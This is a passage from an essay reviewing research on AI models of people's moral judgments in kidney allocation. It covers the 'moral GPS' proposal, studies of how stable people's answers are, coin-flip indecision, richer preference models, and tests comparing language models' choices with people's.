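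### Schaich Borg's moral GPS

Schaich Borg puts more emphasis on helping individuals. Her slide presentation, *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, describes a "moral GPS" that the group is developing. Users train a model of their own moral views when they are calm and have time to think. They can inspect the model and correct it where it misrepresents them, which may help them discover what they think and why. Later, under pressure, they can ask it what their "calm, rested, and thoughtful self" would do. The slides mention job applications and promotions as possible uses besides medicine.

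Users of the moral GPS do much of the correcting themselves and can reject a correction that seems wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would instead use experiments to predict how people would answer if they knew more or were less confused. A calm user can still lack relevant facts, so a moral GPS would need some way to inform its users.

In the interview with Sergay, Schaich Borg described two kinds of feedback. One shows people when a decision conflicts with their earlier choices or with what they have said matters to them. The other compares them with a group, such as their community, their profession or the whole population. A person can be consistently prejudiced, and Schaich Borg hopes that learning how far they differ from others would prompt some reflection.

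Schaich Borg expects difficulties with modeling both individuals and groups. It is hard to collect enough answers from one person to train a good model. Groups supply plenty of data, but somebody must then find a principled way to represent everyone's views, the problem that makes Schaich Borg "most nervous". People with strong moral feelings may also resent a computer that tells them they are contradicting themselves. Schaich Borg considers learning how to present the advice about half of the project.

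### Researchers' values and moral skill

Researchers could use correction to replace the public's values with their own. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer that correction only helps people apply standards they already hold. People criticise their opponents for being ignorant, confused or biased, so they can hardly object when somebody removes the same faults from their own judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong accordingly defines bias as basing a decision on factors that you yourself think should not count.

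This is a good reply when someone disowns a feature and uses it anyway. It is weaker for the other corrections, because the researchers edit the list of features, decide which facts to provide and judge whether somebody is confused. Facts about how drinkers fare after a transplant might move people one way, while facts about the causes of addiction might move them the other way. People can reject information as irrelevant, but they cannot ask for facts they have never heard of.

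The definition of bias also leaves out prejudice that people endorse. Someone who openly believes that men should get kidneys first is not biased under that definition. Sinnott-Armstrong would let North Carolina and California reach different conclusions about patients with criminal records, but says it would be "horrendous" if a state refused kidneys to African Americans. Skorburg and colleagues want their models to follow the consensus that race and religion should not count. These limits are reasonable, but anyone who disagrees with them is held to other people's standards. The group would do better to defend the limits openly as moral commitments, as Baum and Slavkovik ask designers to do, than to present every correction as the person's own.

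People who rely on a moral AI may also get worse at making moral judgments and fail to notice its mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call these dangers overblown and say that the benefits outweigh them, but they offer no evidence. Their comparison with satellite navigation doesn't help, because they praise drivers for trusting the device over their own instincts. Schaich Borg takes the worry more seriously, and told Sergay that doctors might lose their "moral strength" if they stopped practising moral judgment. In The Outline's *Should AI Decide Who Gets a Kidney*, she says that the group does not want AI to replace human decisions, and that AI can reveal people's biases so that they can be discussed.

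How much practice people get at moral judgment depends largely on how they use the computer's advice. A committee that reaches its own verdicts before it sees the computer's still gets plenty of practice, but the surgeon deciding at three in the morning has less opportunity. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that a surgeon who disagrees with the computer should stop and reflect, and perhaps consult an ethics committee if there is time. If there are only a few minutes, the surgeon may have to choose between trusting their own judgment and trusting the computer's.

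## Tests of whether considered moral judgments can be measured and modelled

Correcting a person's moral judgment only makes sense if the person has a fairly steady view. If someone favours the patient with children on Monday and the patient who has waited longer on Thursday, having learned nothing new in between, a program cannot tell which answer to treat as that person's own. Surveys in which people answer each question only once have the same problem, but it goes unnoticed because nobody has a chance to contradict themselves.

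### Response stability

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, including the three leaders of the Duke group, measured response stability in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer when a case is repeated. Participants from Prolific, a website for paid research studies, made 60 choices between pairs of kidney patients per session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared in every session. The researchers varied the patients' positions on the screen and the order of the facts to make repeated cases harder to recognise. They analysed only people who had given at least 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 of 30 participants in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

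A person who picks the same patient 16 times out of 20 has a stability of 80 percent on that case. The lowest possible score is 50 percent, but someone who chose by coin toss would average about 59 percent, because the score counts whichever patient was picked more often.

In the second study, average stability was about 99 percent on the three uncontroversial cases and between 86 and 88 percent on the three controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six. In the first study, stability was 90 percent on the only case that really divided people. If each answer is independent of the last, a person who gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time will give matching answers on two occasions only about 76 percent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

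Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. When Boerstler and colleagues looked only at answers that took at least nine seconds, stability in the second study was 92.1 percent, compared with 93.1 percent for all answers. On the controversial cases, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 to 10 for the usual choice. Complexity also explains little of the change. In one of the uncontroversial cases, the patients differed in all five listed facts, and people still gave the same answer 99 percent of the time.

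The best predictor of instability was how close a person's decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights with the Bradley-Terry model and calculated the gap between the two patients' totals. On the controversial cases, people with smaller gaps were less stable (rank correlation 0.54). Some of this correlation is a product of the method, because the weights were estimated partly from the same unstable answers. But it fits well with the slow responses, since people tend to take longer over close decisions.

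This makes response time a poor measure of reflection. Someone may answer in four seconds because they made up their mind about drinkers years ago, so a researcher who discarded quick answers as thoughtless would lose many settled opinions and keep many hesitant answers. But half of all the answers to the repeated cases took about six seconds or less, so the study cannot show how ten minutes of thought would affect people's answers.

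The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The table shows how often two models made the same prediction when both were random forests, which combine many decision trees.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
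| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Simulated person who always follows one rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Even the simulated person's models disagree on more than a tenth of the pairs, because 60 answers are too few to estimate a model precisely. Agreement between a real person's models is another seven to nine points lower, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. Surprisingly, people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. The table probably understates how consistent people are with themselves, because the models used to compare different people drew on answers from all of each person's sessions and so contain less error than the single-session models.

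Boerstler and colleagues conclude that policies on matters as serious as kidney allocation should not rest on studies that never check whether people's answers change over time. This criticism applies equally to the Moral Machine and to the Duke group's own kidney-exchange study, which questioned each participant once. Random changes in people's answers make preferences look weaker than they are, even in a very large sample. The problem is bigger for a model of one person, such as the moral GPS, because it can't average over many people's answers. Asking the same person again on other days would help, but it would make the survey much longer.

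### Declining to choose

Boerstler and colleagues' participants had to pick a patient every time, so some of the instability in their choices may reflect indifference. A person with little preference between two patients can pick one today and the other tomorrow without changing their mind.

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave fifteen kidney cases to two groups, and only one group could flip a coin instead of choosing. Its 62 members did so in 275 of their 930 answers. Researchers often assume that people flip only when the options are about equal, in which case a forced choice would be a random pick. The results contradict this:

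| How the votes are counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed, flips left out | 89% |
| Coin flip allowed, flips split equally between the patients | 77% |
| Forced choice (60 people) | 83% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient about 71 percent of the time when they had no coin, so they had a preference but would rather not have acted on it. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are alike except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people must choose, they overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most flip the coin if they can. Bigman and Gray found a similar pattern with self-driving cars.

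A larger survey, with 132 people in each group, tested several explanations of indecision, none of which fitted everybody. Some people seemed to flip a coin when the two patients had similar claims. Others seemed to do so when both had strong claims, perhaps because they did not want to turn either away.

These results count against the Moral Machine and the Duke group's forced-choice studies, and they support giving people the option to flip a coin. They also complicate the Duke group's use of the coin to learn which differences are too small to matter, because someone who flips may think the difference matters a great deal but not want to be responsible for the decision.

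### Reasoning that fixed weights miss

A survey records what people choose but not why. In 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people in the United States, who imagined themselves as community members of a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. The interviewers asked which facts about patients should count, then had each person reason aloud about three pairs of patients. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study had wavered over two of these pairs.

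The study's twenty participants valued the same facts differently and for different reasons. For example, some saw years on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, and others thought whoever had waited longest deserved to go first. Participants also decided in different ways, often with shortcuts. One looked at expected years of life and considered dependents only if the years were close, while another gave each patient points. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said more information might change their answer. Thirteen thought AI could be useful for these decisions, but seventeen urged caution and wanted substantial human oversight.

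Much of this reasoning does not fit a fixed set of weights. If a model adds 0.5 points for each dependent, a second child always counts as much as the first. One participant rejected this, saying that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent, so what matters is whether there are any children. A single weight fitted to this person's choices would count the first child too little and the second too much. Half the participants used a threshold of this kind or some other uneven scale. How much one fact mattered could also depend on others. Two people counted children only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar.

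One interview poses a particular problem for the Duke method. The participant had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not matter, but while comparing two patients began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. The correction that Skorburg and colleagues propose would remove working hours from this person's model, even though the participant had thought of a reason to count them rather than slipped into a bias. Before deleting a feature, researchers would need to point out the conflict and ask which view the person now holds. The moral GPS would let users answer that question, but automatic correction would not.

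Keswani and colleagues conclude that current models are too limited to replace human input. Simple weights miss thresholds and interactions, while neural networks may predict choices without reaching them in a way people would recognise. Any fixed model also leaves out what people learn by discussing their reasons. The researchers suggest richer models of individuals, short interviews to supplement surveys, and citizens' assemblies for decisions that affect everyone. Their evidence counts against the plain sums of weights used in both the Moral Machine voting program and the Duke group's early work. However, people's explanations may not match what drives their choices, and a model can be wrong about someone's reasoning and still predict their decisions.

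Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to represent this reasoning directly. Their model first converts each fact about a patient into a score, using a separate rule *h* for each feature, and then adds up the differences between the patients:

P(A over B) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)])

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values for feature *i*, and σ converts the total into a probability. If every *h* is a straight line, this is the ordinary model with fixed weights. But *h* can rise with the first dependent and then stay flat, and another version lets the rule for one feature depend on a different feature.

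On Boerstler and colleagues' data, the best version predicted about 90 percent of choices in each study. Logistic regression, a standard method with fixed weights, predicted 90 and 89 percent. The new model's main benefit is that it shows how different factors affect a person's choices. For one participant, it showed that having any dependents mattered far more than how many, and that years of life counted only for patients without dependents. The data include no explanations from this participant, so they cannot confirm that the person reasoned this way. Cousins and colleagues also simulated people who followed known rules. In these simulations, the new model predicted 89 percent of choices, compared with 85 percent for logistic regression, and recovered thresholds that logistic regression missed.

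So fixed weights may predict people's choices adequately even if they describe people's thinking poorly. That might be enough for a computer that only breaks ties, but giving a rejected patient the reason for a decision requires a model that also describes the reasoning correctly.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, also found that simple weights predict well. They argue that comparing individual patients confuses the means with the ends, an objection that applies to the Duke group and, by extension, to the Moral Machine. Their 26 participants, from academic communities, instead compared results for the whole transplant system, such as average years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and access for disadvantaged patients, and could answer that two sets of results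 were "too close to call".

After about 40 questions per person, the fitted weights predicted 76 percent of answers to ten new questions, or 80 percent when the researchers left out the "too close to call" answers. Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in writing. The weights predicted 82 percent of these participants' answers, while language models given the explanations predicted at most 79 percent. The difference was about four answers out of 130, so the weights were not clearly better, but the explanations gave the language models no advantage. People may use fewer thresholds when they compare system-wide statistics than when they think about somebody's children.

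In simulations with data from 2019, a policy designed around the participants' average weights achieved 95 percent of the best possible score, while current American policy achieved 66 percent. Because the score uses those same weights, the comparison shows that a computer can optimize policy for the participants' priorities, but not that those priorities are good. One weakness of the study, shared with other single-session surveys, is that nobody answered again on another day.

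### Asking fewer questions, or none

Many of these methods take up a lot of participants' time. Active learning could reduce that time by using each person's earlier answers to choose the next question that would reveal the most. The Duke group's plan to ask only about the most informative conflicts depends on a technique like this.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested active learning on simulated people. When answers were only slightly noisy and the model was roughly right, active learning could need fewer questions than random selection. It lost this advantage when the model was badly wrong or when people's weights varied a lot from one answer to the next. When simulated people changed their views drastically and there were many features, it did no better than random selection and sometimes worse,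 because early answers had steered it towards the wrong questions. This problem affects the Duke method more than the Moral Machine, which generated its dilemmas largely at random. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the close calls that reveal the most about a person's weights are also where answers are least stable.

A more radical shortcut would be to ask a language model instead of people. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave cases from the Duke studies to nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' answers matched people's when one patient clearly had the stronger claim, but in contested cases the models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models also showed much less disagreement than people did. In one set of cases, 17 percent of human answers went against the majority, compared with at most about 6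 percent of any model's answers. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when given that option.

Further training on 3,960 human decisions raised the best model's accuracy from 58 to 77 percent, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The trained models flipped the coin more often, but mostly in cases where the human had made a choice. Much stronger language models have since come out and may behave differently. The results do not count against either crowdsourcing or the Duke method and, if anything, are a reason to keep asking people for their judgments.

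### Whether reflection changes the answers

None of these studies directly compared the answers people give straight away with those they give after learning relevant facts and having time to think. The Duke method depends on the two sets of answers differing, and on people preferring their later ones.

The interviews come closest to such a test, since four of twenty people changed their opinions while explaining them. But the study had no comparison group, and the interviewers' questions may have influenced the answers. A proper test would need some participants who simply answered twice, because people change roughly one answer in seven on hard cases without learning anything new. Researchers would also have to ask the people who changed their minds which answer they now stand by.

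Feedback could also sway people without improving their judgment. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, told participants that an AI had assessed their values, but the assessments were random. The researchers told some people that they cared more about patients' life expectancy than about dependents, and told others the reverse. The researchers then measured how often people chose the patient with the longer life expectancy.

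In a study of 322 people, participants whom the supposed AI had described as caring more about life expectancy made that choice 56 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for people who received no assessment. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). In another study, of 369 people, the figures were 45 and 40 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the same assessment supposedly came from "expert psychologists", the figure was 60 percent, a clear effect (p < 0.001). Telling people that they cared more about dependents had no reliable effect in either study.

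The evidence that false feedback from an AI sways people is therefore weak, but false feedback from an apparent authority can sway them. This is mainly a concern for the Duke method, because Schaich Borg wants to tell people when a decision conflicts with their values. If they then change the decision, that alone does not show the feedback was right. The Moral Machine gave its feedback only at the end of a session, when it could no longer affect the answers.

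An assessment may influence people less if they have already made decisions of their own. In Chan and colleagues' first study, 91 people made ten decisions before they received an assessment, and it had no detectable effect on their next ten. The researchers suspect that these participants had already settled on a rule. One small study cannot establish this, but it gives some support to Sinnott-Armstrong's idea that committee members should write down their own verdicts before they see the computer's.
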